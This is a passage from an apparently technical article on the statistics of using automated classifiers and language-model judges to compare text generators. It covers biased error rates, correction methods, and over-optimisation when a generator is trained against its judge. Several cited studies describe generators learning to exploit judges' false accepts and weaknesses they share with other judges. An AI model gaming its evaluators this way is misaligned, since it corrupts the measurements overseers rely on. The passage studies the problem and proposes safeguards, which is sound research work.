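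In *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*, von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022) calculated the smallest observed difference between two generators that would count as significant for metrics of different accuracy. With 1,000 verdicts per generator, it is about 11 points for a metric that is right 70% of the time on both good and bad outputs, and about 4 points for a perfect metric. Getting it down to 2 points takes 10,000 verdicts from a metric that is right at least 85% of the time. A study planned around one of these thresholds would miss a true difference of that size about half the time.

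They also tried their method on three translation systems. Experts had found 67%, 64% and 58% of the translations free of errors, based on 527 ratings per system. With only 100 of those ratings per system, no difference between the systems was significant, even with 1,000 added verdicts per system from the automatic metric BleuRT. BleuRT's sensitivity and specificity were only about 0.6.

### How the order can reverse

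If the error rates differ, the difference in reported fractions has two more terms:

p(B) − p(A) = J(A) × [θ(B) − θ(A)] + θ(B) × [Se(B) − Se(A)] − [1 − θ(B)] × [Sp(B) − Sp(A)]

The first term is the true difference between the generators, shrunk as before. The other terms arise because the classifier behaves differently on the two generators' outputs. If their sum has the opposite sign to the first term and is larger in magnitude, the classifier scores rank the generators in the wrong order.

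Suppose experts would accept 60% of A's outputs and 55% of B's. The classifier has a sensitivity of 0.92 for both, but its specificity is 0.80 on A's outputs and 0.60 on B's, perhaps because B's bad outputs are better written. The reported fractions are

p(A) = 0.92 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 63.2%

p(B) = 0.92 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 68.6%

The worse generator leads by 5.4 points. The true difference contributes −3.6 points and the lower specificity contributes +9.

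A much smaller difference in specificity would be enough to put B ahead. The two scores are equal when the classifier's specificity on B's outputs is 0.72, and B scores higher below that. To have the same 80% chance of detecting a drop from 0.80 to 0.72, experts would have to find about 440 unacceptable outputs from each generator, which means labelling 1,000 or more from each.

The same mechanism could explain the whole 8.4-point gain from extra demonstrations in the contract study. If the true success rate stayed at 47% but specificity fell from 0.70 to 0.54, the score would rise by that amount. This might happen if the demonstrations taught LLaMA the wording of acceptable clauses without making the terms better.

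*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to judge other models' answers and found that each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company or family. When a judge would give the same wrong answer as the generator, it marks that answer as right.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found a pattern that favours stronger generators. Three language models judged fixes from 35 coding agents on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues that grades each fix by running tests. The judges didn't see the test results. GPT-6 Sol, one of the judges, accepted 2% of the failed fixes from one agent and 69% from another. On the same tasks, the judges accepted failed fixes from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the worse half. A stronger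 agent's failures apparently look more like successes. Since the other pattern favours weak generators, a developer can't assume which way the bias will go.

Li also reports a case where a judge's scores reversed the ranking of two generators, with an interval that excluded zero. On retail tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, GPT-4o's success rate was 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, according to the benchmark's check of the final database. GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead, with an interval of 11.8 to 24.1. The likely reason is a rule against calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule about seven times per successful conversation, while GPT-4o broke it about once every two successful conversations. The database check doesn't test for these violations, but GPT-6 Sol often cited them when rejecting Claude's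 conversations. If success requires full compliance with policy, GPT-6 Sol's ranking may be correct.

### Simulations and a case with known answers

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, by James Fiedler, examines the effect of measuring a classifier's error rates on one generator and using them to correct the scores of two. With shared error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction reduces to dividing the reported difference by J. The correction therefore cannot fix a reversed ranking, and it makes the false difference larger. In the example above, using A's error rates for both generators increases B's false lead from 5.4 points to 7.5.

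Fiedler first simulated two generators whose true success rates differ by 5 points. One set of simulations varied J for generator A while keeping B's J 0.05 higher. The raw difference was always biased, though only slightly when J was high. Shared correction gave intervals that missed the true difference too often even at moderate J, and more often as J fell.

The other set fixed A's J at 0.3 and raised B's from 0.3 to 0.6. When both were 0.3, the raw scores understated the difference, as the formula for equal error rates predicts. As B's J rose, the shared correction became more biased and eventually less accurate than no correction. PPI++ stayed close to its nominal 95% coverage in both sets when it used separate labels for each generator. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections avoided most of the bias but were much noisier.

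The data in these simulations follow the assumptions of separate calibration exactly, so Fiedler's case study is a harder test. It compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key gives each model's true accuracy. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, assessed whether each model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

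Fiedler used only the labels on Qwen's answers for the shared correction, as if Qwen were the current model and Gemma were a new model with no labelled answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 | Mathematics, Mistral Large | Mathematics, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
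| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate, twice the labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |
| PPI++, separate, same number of labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |
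| PPI++, separate, twice the labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | −0.4 (−4.4 to +3.7) |

In biology, the raw scores and the shared correction both put the worse model, Qwen, ahead of Gemma, with intervals that exclude zero. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Most of this gap came from sensitivity, as the judge marked 99% of Qwen's correct answers as correct but only 75% of Gemma's. For Gemma's score minus Qwen's, putting the published error rates into the formula for unequal rates gives +1.8 points from the true difference, −18.5 from sensitivity and +1.1 from specificity. The total of −15.6 is close to the observed −12.7.

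PPI++ ranked the two generators correctly but estimated the gap between them at 13 to 15 points, and three of its four biology intervals miss the true value. The calibration questions were probably responsible. The published error rates imply that Gemma answered about 193 of the 239 calibration questions correctly and Qwen about 163, a gap of 12.6 points, compared with 4.8 on the test questions. PPI++ relies mainly on the expert labels when the judge is weak, so it reproduced the larger gap that the split happened to create in the calibration questions.

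The mathematics result is more worrying in practice because there was little warning. J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and for both judges the interval for the difference in J between the two models included zero. Yet Qwen had a confident lead under both the raw scores and the shared correction, even though the models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the difference in J with its interval, but treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing calibration.

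Raw comparisons can also be right by luck, as in law, where Mistral Large overstated both models' accuracy by similar amounts and the raw difference was 2.5 points against a true 2.6. In engineering, scores from the same judge put Gemma 9.3 points ahead when the true lead was 1.2, and the shared correction increased the estimated lead to 20.8. These results come from two small models and a judging task made harder by hiding the answer, so they don't show how often such failures occur elsewhere.

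### Separate calibration and paired prompts

If each generator has its own calibration sample, the classifier's error rates don't have to match across generators. However, experts must then label outputs from every generator, including each new version. With a fixed labeling budget, each generator gets only a share of the labels, as in the table's PPI++ row with the same number of labels.

Li tested what happens when a team updates an agent without re-measuring the judge's error rates. Across 20 pairs of successive versions and three judges, raw scores misstated the difference in success rates by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with error rates measured on the old one raised the average error to 19.5 points and made the comparison worse in 59 of 60 cases. The judges were weak, with a median J between 0.19 and 0.38, so dividing by J would have amplified noise even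 if the error rates had been the same for both versions. But in simulations where they were the same, the error grew only 1.7-fold on average, compared with 5.2-fold in the real data.

Both generators should answer the same prompts, and the analysis should keep the two outputs for each prompt together. Some prompts are easy and some are hard for both generators. Subtracting within each prompt removes that shared variation:

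Var[z(B) − z(A)] = Var[z(B)] + Var[z(A)] − 2 × Cov[z(A), z(B)]

Here z is 1 if the classifier accepts the output and 0 if it does not. Suppose the classifier accepts 60% of A's outputs and 64% of B's on 1,000 prompts, and accepts only one of the two outputs on a quarter of the prompts. Treating the outputs as unrelated gives a margin of ±4.3 points, so the interval around the 4-point difference includes zero. Pairing the outputs by prompt gives a margin of ±3.1 points, so the interval excludes zero. A developer who computes the interval by resampling should draw prompts and take both outputs for each one.

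Pairing saves expert labels too. Li calculates that if two versions' outcomes differ on 25% of tasks, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 778 labelled pairs, or 1,556 labels. Using separate prompts for each version would take about 3,000 labels. In the earlier example of a reversed order, checking whether specificity had dropped by 8 points would take more expert labels than comparing the generators directly.

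The developer can then apply PPI++ to the differences:

θ(B) − θ(A) = d(cal) + λ × [g(test) − g(cal)]

where d(cal) is the difference in the experts' acceptance rates on the labelled prompts, and g is the difference in the classifier's acceptance rates on the unlabelled or labelled prompts. Random sampling of the labelled prompts keeps this estimate centred on the true difference for any fixed λ, even if the classifier favours one generator.

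The classifier may add little precision. With 80 labelled tasks, Li's average interval was 14.9 points wide with the labels alone and 14.2 with PPI++. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the difference between their scores comes from the minority of tasks where their outcomes differ. On another benchmark, of web agents with expert labels, the judges' J was also lower on such tasks, at 0.55 against 0.67 elsewhere. With only 20 labelled tasks, the PPI++ intervals missed the true difference about 10% of the time instead of 5%, and Li suggests using at least about 40.

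### Estimating bias and quality in one regression

A developer with several judges, generators and human graders can analyse them together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose a Bayesian regression for this. For accept-or-reject verdicts, the basic form is

log-odds of acceptance = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × generator + β₃ × (grader × generator)

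With two graders, the grader variable is +1 for the classifier and −1 for the human, and the generator variable is coded the same way. β₁ measures how lenient the classifier is overall, β₂ measures how much better one generator scores than the other, and β₃ measures whether the gap between the generators depends on the grader. When comparing generators, overall leniency matters much less than a non-zero β₃.

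The Bayesian method gives each coefficient a probability distribution, from which the developer can read an interval. The model can also include terms for each question's difficulty and each output's length. If length raises the classifier's scores more than the human graders' scores, the classifier will have a larger length coefficient. When there are many graders, the model treats each one's leniency as a draw from a distribution for humans or for automatic graders, so estimates for graders with few labels also use data from the rest of their group.

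Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method only on simulated data. In one example, a human and two automatic graders score answers from two language models, and each automatic grader comes from the same family as one of the models. The estimates suggest that the graders favour their own family, but the intervals overlap, and Dubois and colleagues say more data would be needed. In another example, Krippendorff's alpha is below zero, which would normally suggest that the graders disagree badly. Removing each grader's average leniency raises alpha substantially, so most of the disagreement came from constant differences in leniency. The institute's free HiBayes package includes the statistical models.

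For binary verdicts, β₃ can differ from zero even when the classifier has the same error rates on both generators. Suppose the generators have true success rates of 80% and 40%, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.70 on both. It accepts 79.6% of the first generator's outputs and 54.8% of the second's. The gap in log-odds is therefore 1.79 for the experts but 1.17 for the classifier, which makes β₃ nonzero. To test for unequal error rates, the developer should model the classifier's verdict with the expert's label, the generator and their product as predictors. If the error rates are equal, the generator has no effect once the model includes the expert's label.

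### Ranking systems and judging single outputs

Supporters of automatic metrics often point out that these metrics rank systems much as people do. Researchers measure this agreement in two ways, both defined in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026). For system-level correlation, they average each system's scores over all inputs, then correlate the metric's averages with the human averages. For sample-level correlation, they correlate the metric's scores with the human scores across systems for each input, then average those correlations over all inputs.

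Automatic scores usually agree with human judgments more closely when comparing whole systems than when scoring individual answers. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of open-ended questions that require local knowledge, LLaMA 3.3 70B's scores had a system-level correlation above 0.95 with human judgments in most conditions, and even simple measures of word overlap exceeded 0.85 on text questions. For individual answers, metrics based on language models reached only about 0.6 to 0.8. In search evaluation, *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) reports that system rankings based on model and human judgments typically agree with a Kendall's tau above 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement, although the models often give higher grades than people do.

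Averaging explains much of the difference, since random mistakes on single outputs largely cancel over hundreds of them, though mistakes that consistently favour one system do not. A high correlation also depends on how far apart the systems are. Li's coding agents solved between 20% and 78% of the tasks, and a classifier with a J of only 0.2 would still score the best agent more than 11 points above the worst.

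The correlation is much less informative when two systems are of similar quality. Li's judges ranked the 35 agents fairly well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.71 to 0.79. But in eight of the 60 version comparisons, their scores showed a significant improvement and the test results did not. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) raises the same concern about search systems, citing evidence that judges with a high overall correlation do not reliably identify the best systems.

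The gap can be even wider for small edits. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) tested whether a low-compute classifier agreed with two models that predict whether a scientific paper will be accepted. The classifier ranked existing papers much like one of the models and moderately like the other, but its ranking of rewritten paragraphs matched neither. Choosing rewrites by its score gave no detectable advantage over choosing at random. The test compared the classifier with other models, not human reviewers, but contract revision also involves small edits. A classifier that separates good clauses from bad across many contracts may still be unable to tell which of two rewrites of the same clause a lawyer would prefer.

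## Scoring a generator that was trained against the same classifier

A comparison of two generators is unreliable when the classifier makes mistakes at different rates on their outputs. Training one generator on the classifier's score can directly create that difference, because it rewards every output the classifier accepts, including bad ones. If training continues long enough, the classifier's score can keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

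### How optimisation finds the false accepts

The simplest kind of optimisation is to sample several outputs and keep one that the classifier accepts. Suppose a classifier has the contract study's sensitivity of 0.92 and specificity of 0.70, and 60% of a generator's rewrites are acceptable. Out of 1,000 rewrites, the classifier accepts 552 good and 120 bad ones, so 82% of the accepted rewrites are good. Now suppose the developer draws several rewrites of each clause and keeps the first that the classifier accepts, or the last if it rejects them all. The figures below are calculated assuming that rewrites of the same clause are independent. The last column shows the result of the Rogan–Gladen correction with the original error rates.

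| Rewrites per clause | Reported fraction | True success rate | Specificity on the kept rewrites | Corrected with the old rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 60% | 0.70 | 60% |
| 2 | 89% | 75% | 0.37 | 96% |
| 4 | 99% | 81% | 0.05 | 111% |

The kept rewrites are better, but the classifier accepts nearly all the bad ones that remain, so its specificity falls to near zero even though the classifier hasn't changed. As the developer draws more rewrites, the reported fraction approaches 100%, while the true success rate can't rise above 82%. In practice, rewrites of the same clause resemble each other, so both figures would probably rise more slowly.

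Reinforcement learning can do more damage because it changes what the generator writes. In each round, the generator produces several outputs, the classifier scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The next round starts from the updated generator, so if the classifier reliably accepts some kind of bad output, that kind can become more common with every round, even if it was rare at first.

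It does have to occur sometimes, however. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, point out that training can reinforce a flaw only if the generator produces it and the judge accepts it. With N outputs per training step, the expected number of rewarded outputs with a given flaw is

N × (share of outputs with the flaw) × (share of those that the judge accepts)

They measured both shares before training. In all 12 main runs where the generator came to exploit a flaw, the first flaw it exploited had the highest product of the two shares, but that flaw had the highest acceptance rate in only six. As the first flaw spreads and the average reward rises, a second flaw that the judge accepts more often can overtake it.

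The same experiments also give some reason to expect less exploitation from the contract generator. Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the flaws into their generator because the original model almost never produced them, and runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation within 300 training steps. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where a false accept is often the only rewarded output in its group. The contract generator started with an acceptance rate of 59% to 68%, so it probably had many good rewrites to learn from.

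Repeated prompt tuning is the same kind of selection done by hand. A developer tries several prompts, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats. Some of each improvement may come from false accepts. Revising outputs on a judge's advice can also make them worse, even without any training. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a model revised its answers using reports from a judge that couldn't see the instructions. The share of constraints the answers met fell from 84% to 70%, and the loss grew with each round. Telling the model to revise without a report gave 87%. The contract classifier has a milder form of this problem because it scores a revision without seeing the rest of the contract.

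### The reward and the metric in the contract study

Topollai and colleagues trained only the generator and kept the retrieval component and classifier frozen. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. The reward for each rewrite was the classifier's estimate of the probability that the rewrite was acceptable. They trained a small set of added weights (LoRA, rank 8) at a learning rate of 0.00001, with four PPO epochs and a clipping limit of 0.2.

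The training also penalised the generator for drifting away from the original model, with a coefficient of 0.1. In the usual form of this method, the generator maximises

average reward − 0.1 × KL

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each of the trained generator's outputs, the output's probability under the trained model is divided by its probability under the original, and KL is the average logarithm of that ratio. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

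The paper doesn't report how far the generator drifted, but the penalty coefficient suggests a limit. The reward can't exceed 1. If the untrained generator's average reward was about 0.6, close to its acceptance rate, training could raise it by at most 0.4. The penalty for drifting more than 4 nats would then be larger than any possible gain in reward.

After the generator was trained, the same classifier judged its rewrites, giving the reported 80.8% and 81.9%. Topollai and colleagues conclude that training brought the rewrites "closer to ground-truth acceptable edits", but they report no expert labels on those rewrites. They acknowledge that the classifier was trained on synthetic data and suggest replacing its reward with one based on expert judgments.

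### What the reported 81.9% could mean

The classifier's specificity of 0.70 was measured on revisions from real negotiations, so it could be much lower on rewrites from a generator trained to raise the classifier's score. The table shows what a reported 81.9% would mean if specificity were lower, with sensitivity held at 0.92. These figures are calculations that do not appear in the paper.

| Specificity on the trained generator's rewrites | True success rate | Bad rewrites among those accepted |
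|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 84% | 6% |
| 0.50 | 76% | 15% |
| 0.40 | 68% | 23% |
| 0.30 | 54% | 39% |
| 0.20 | 16% | 82% |

The true rate falls slowly at first and then very fast, because Youden's J approaches zero. At a specificity of 0.18, the classifier would accept 81.9% of the clauses from a generator that never wrote an acceptable one.

The corrected rate for the untrained generator with five demonstrations was 60%. If specificity fell to about 0.34 during training, the true rate would still be 60%, and the whole rise from 67.5% to 81.9% would come from extra false accepts. With one demonstration, the break-even specificity is about 0.29. If specificity fell below these values, training would have made the rewrites worse.

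Training on the classifier's score probably makes good rewrites easier for the classifier to recognise, so holding sensitivity at 0.92 also overstates the true rate. If sensitivity rose to 1, the true rate would be 74% at a specificity of 0.70 and 64% at 0.50, and the gain would disappear at 0.46.

The score of 81.9% is therefore compatible with a large improvement, no improvement or a decline in true quality. Some or all of the gain may still be real, because the classifier's specificity would have to fall a lot to cancel it, and optimising an imperfect score often improves true quality for a while.

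### Experiments that measured both scores

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic demonstration of what happens when a generator is optimised against the model that scores it. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. They trained smaller proxy models to predict the gold model's preferences between pairs of outputs. They then optimised a generator against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked both scores. The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

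For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve

R = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL drift, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting value at d = α/β. Larger proxies and more training data gave a higher peak.

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting outputs with a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the expected true gain is only a fraction of the proxy gain:

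Var(true score) / [Var(true score) + Var(noise)]

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. But in this model the true score never falls as the proxy score rises. The observed decline in the true score means the proxy's errors had some other structure. For example, the proxy may have consistently overrated one kind of poor output.

A generator's gains on the classifier it was trained against can be real. In an early study, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) reduced a language model's toxicity in several ways, including removing training documents that Perspective API scored as toxic. Both Perspective API scores and human ratings showed that toxicity had fallen. After the strongest interventions, however, most of the outputs that Perspective API still scored as highly toxic were harmless according to the human raters.

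Some of that is arithmetic, since false alarms make up more of the flagged outputs as toxic ones become rare. But the mistakes also followed a pattern. For one heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Welbl and colleagues doubted that lowering the automatic score further would make the text less toxic to people.

Recent experiments with language-model judges are less encouraging. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small generators on school mathematics problems, using a frozen judge's score as the reward. The judge was given the problem and the generator's solution but not the correct answer, which Wang used to measure true accuracy. The table gives five of the 12 pairings, all with judges from the Qwen2.5 family. Specificity is calculated from the published false acceptance rates on answers written during training.

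| Judge size | Generator size | Specificity | Test answers accepted | Test answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.55 → 0.01 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.74 → 0.14 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.84 → 0.53 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.64 → 0.22 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.78 → 0.46 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

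Acceptance rose in every pairing where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on test problems never rose by more than 4 points at any stage. The accepted wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong final sum. Wang then repeated the training but rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones. The larger generator's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so it could have improved more than it did with the judge's reward. The smaller generator showed no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judge.

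The larger judges lost a smaller share of their specificity. The 7-billion-parameter judge's specificity fell by about 0.3 with each generator, to about 60% of its original value. A loss of that size would lower the contract classifier's specificity from 0.70 to 0.40 and put the true success rate at 68%, still above the untrained generator's 60%. This is only a rough guide, because Wang used no drift penalty and a quite different task.

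Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a larger gap between acceptance and accuracy when a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on its own verdicts about its answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed near 20%, and its specificity fell from 0.35 to 0.09. Rewarding correct answers instead, with the same algorithm and data, raised accuracy by 3 points and left the gap almost unchanged.

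The size of the gap depended on how often the generator was right. To keep accuracy low, Zhou had made the model answer without reasoning first. When the models could reason step by step and were right 76% to 88% of the time, the gap was only 9 to 13 points. The gap, p − θ, can never exceed 1 − θ because the classifier can wrongly accept only bad outputs, so its maximum is lower when the generator is right more often.

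*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied general requests, which, like contract clause revision and unlike school mathematics, often have no single right answer. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold standard and scored about 164,000 examples for training smaller judges. Generators trained against judges that gave a score without reasoning first mostly reached the maximum score from their own judge, but their gold-standard scores all eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it. These judges had agreed closely with the gold standard before any generator was optimised against them, so high accuracy on a fixed test set is weak protection against this problem.

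### Metric interference in machine translation

Translation researchers face the same problem because they use automatic quality metrics both to build systems and to score them. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this metric interference. It is direct if the metric picks among finished outputs, and indirect if the metric influences the model through training data or reward, as in the contract study.

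In one experiment, Pombal and colleagues generated 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English sentence and used the COMET metric to choose one. The COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while BLEU, which measures only word overlap, fell from 44.5 to 40.2. The drop in BLEU alone doesn't prove that the translations got worse. But a system built this way also entered the WMT24 translation competition, where it ranked first for all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics but not for all 11 in human evaluation.

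Indirect interference was milder. When the researchers used one metric to select training data, the resulting model also scored better on most other metrics than a model trained on randomly selected data. Each metric still tended to favour the model trained on data selected with that metric, so it was unclear which metric had selected the best data. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning on a metric's score, which the contract study used.

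Switching to another metric may not help much. Selecting translations with COMET also distorted the scores of related metrics, which have similar designs and training data. In the competition data, several other metrics, each used alone, ranked the affected system against its rivals no more accurately than COMET did.

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It learns to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that COMET did not influence, then substitutes its predictions for the COMET scores of a system that COMET did influence. This raised a measure of agreement with human rankings from 0.678 to 0.685 among the best systems, but barely changed it across all systems.

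A better precaution is to evaluate outputs with different metrics from the model that selected them, and to include human evaluation. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses one fixed quality model only to choose translations, then scores them with several other metrics and adds a human evaluation for English to Japanese.

### Why a second classifier can share the same errors

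A second classifier that was not used in training can serve as a check, but it may make many of the same mistakes as the first. Zhou had models from other families and of larger sizes judge the 4-billion-parameter model's answers before and after training. All of them accepted a larger share of the wrong answers after training. The share rose from 76% to 92% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 48% to 57% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. J fell to between 0.05 and 0.17 for every judge, including the largest.

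A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers when approval had to be unanimous. It would have accepted about 47% if the judges' errors had been independent. Zhou attributes this to all the judges responding to how plausible an answer looks. Training makes wrong answers more plausible, so all the judges become more likely to accept them at the same time. Voting rules can't fix this if each judge relies on the same signal.

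Using several judges during training has similar limits. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average score from four models of different families. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose at first, then declined while the reward kept increasing. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that ensembles help most when their members differ before being fine-tuned as judges. Members with related data and architectures can share the errors that the generator learns to exploit.

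A generator can learn to exploit even the gold-standard judge. Some of the generators that Liu and colleagues trained against reasoning judges scored very well with gpt-oss-120b, their gold-standard judge, and one also did well on a separate benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. When the researchers read that generator's outputs, they found it had learned to exploit weaknesses common to the judges instead of doing the tasks well.

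For the contract system, a second classifier trained on the same 27,000 synthetic revisions would probably repeat any mistakes the first one learned from the tracked-edit rule. Using the same embedding model would add another shared weakness. If two clauses with different payment limits have almost the same embedding, no classifier built on those embeddings can easily tell them apart.

A second classifier would be more useful if it had labels from other contracts or other experts, a different underlying model, and information that the first one lacked. Zhou's most successful remedy changed how the judge reached its verdict. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers. Telling it to recompute the solution without first committing to an answer left the rate at 71.9%. A clause has no single correct wording to commit to,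 but a separate program could extract amounts and dates and compare them with the company's limits.

If the second classifier's score falls while the first's rises, the developer has good reason to suspect over-optimisation. If both rise, the output may be better or the classifiers may be making the same mistake, so agreement is less informative. The developer must keep the second classifier out of decisions about prompts and training, or it becomes another target of optimisation.

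### Limiting optimisation and stopping early

How much optimisation a classifier can withstand depends on how much labelled data went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit for proxies trained on comparisons between pairs of outputs. The best achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the permitted KL drift. Once K is larger than about log M, further drift brings no reliable improvement. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain closely followed the predicted √log M.

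Ten times as many comparisons allow about 2.3 nats more drift. Picking the best of n samples gives a drift of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the developer can choose from roughly ten times as many samples. With few labels, there may be little room for drift. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The contract classifier learned from acceptability labels, so neither result sets an exact limit for it, but 27,000 variations on about 400 real examples carry much less information than 27,000 independent judgments.

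A drift penalty is a weak safeguard. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like early stopping and did not improve the true score at a given amount of drift. Liu and colleagues also saw the gold-standard score decline despite a penalty. In the two of Wang's pairings with published figures, the generators had drifted between 5 and 16 nats by the time the judge had lost 30% of its initial specificity. The 4-nat limit estimated for the contract study is below that range, which is mildly reassuring. But the same amount of drift can have very different effects under different methods. Keeping the best of four samples produces only 0.6 nats of drift, yet a similar selection rule cut specificity to 0.05 (see the first table of this section).

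Early stopping works better if experts decide when to stop. The developer saves the generator at several points in training, has experts label a random sample of outputs from each version, and keeps the version with the highest true success rate. The classifier's score usually keeps rising after that point, so it can't show when to stop. A fall in specificity isn't a reliable signal either. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the judge had lost 30% of its specificity before the accuracy of the generator's training answers peaked.

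The labels used to choose a version in this way no longer give a fair estimate of its success rate. Suppose five versions each have a true success rate of 70%, and experts label 50 outputs from each. The highest of the five scores will be about 77% on average, through luck alone, so the final estimate needs a new sample of labeled outputs.

### Fresh expert labels after training

Experts can often settle the main question with few labels. In the contract study, they could start by labeling a random sample of 50 rewrites that the classifier accepted. About three of the 50 would be bad if specificity were still 0.70, and about 20 would be bad if it had fallen to 0.30. The 95% intervals for these two results, 2% to 16% and 28% to 54%, don't overlap.

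To find out whether training helped, the experts should label a mix of rewrites from the trained and untrained generators without knowing which generator wrote each one. If the true rates were 84% and 60%, as the corrected figures suggest, fewer than 60 rewrites from each generator would give an 80% chance of a significant difference at the 5% level. Using the same clauses for both would probably reduce that number. Detecting a smaller gain, such as from 60% to 68%, would take about 560 rewrites from each generator on separate clauses.

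These samples should include both accepted and rejected rewrites, in known proportions, so that the developer can estimate the trained generator's success rate directly. PPI++ can then add the classifier's verdicts on the remaining rewrites, and will give them little weight if training has made them uninformative. The developer has to repeat the labelling after any further round of training.

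## Scoring text unlike the text the classifier learned from

Training a generator on the classifier's score can make the generator's outputs differ from the text on which the developer measured the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. This can also happen without training, when the developer switches generators, gives the generator a new type of contract or works with lawyers who have different requirements. Researchers call such differences distribution shift.

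### Three changes with different effects

| What changes | Example from contract revision | Sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The share of acceptable outputs | A better generator makes the same mistakes less often | Stay the same |
| The kind of text | More of the bad rewrites differ from good ones only in an amount or a date | Can change |
| The standard of acceptability | A new vendor objects to terms that other vendors accept | Can change, even if the text doesn't |

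When only the share of acceptable outputs changes, the Rogan–Gladen correction still works, but the chance that a single verdict is correct changes. With the contract classifier's sensitivity of 0.92 and specificity of 0.70, 82% of the clauses it accepts are good when 60% of all clauses are good, and 92% are good when 80% of all clauses are.

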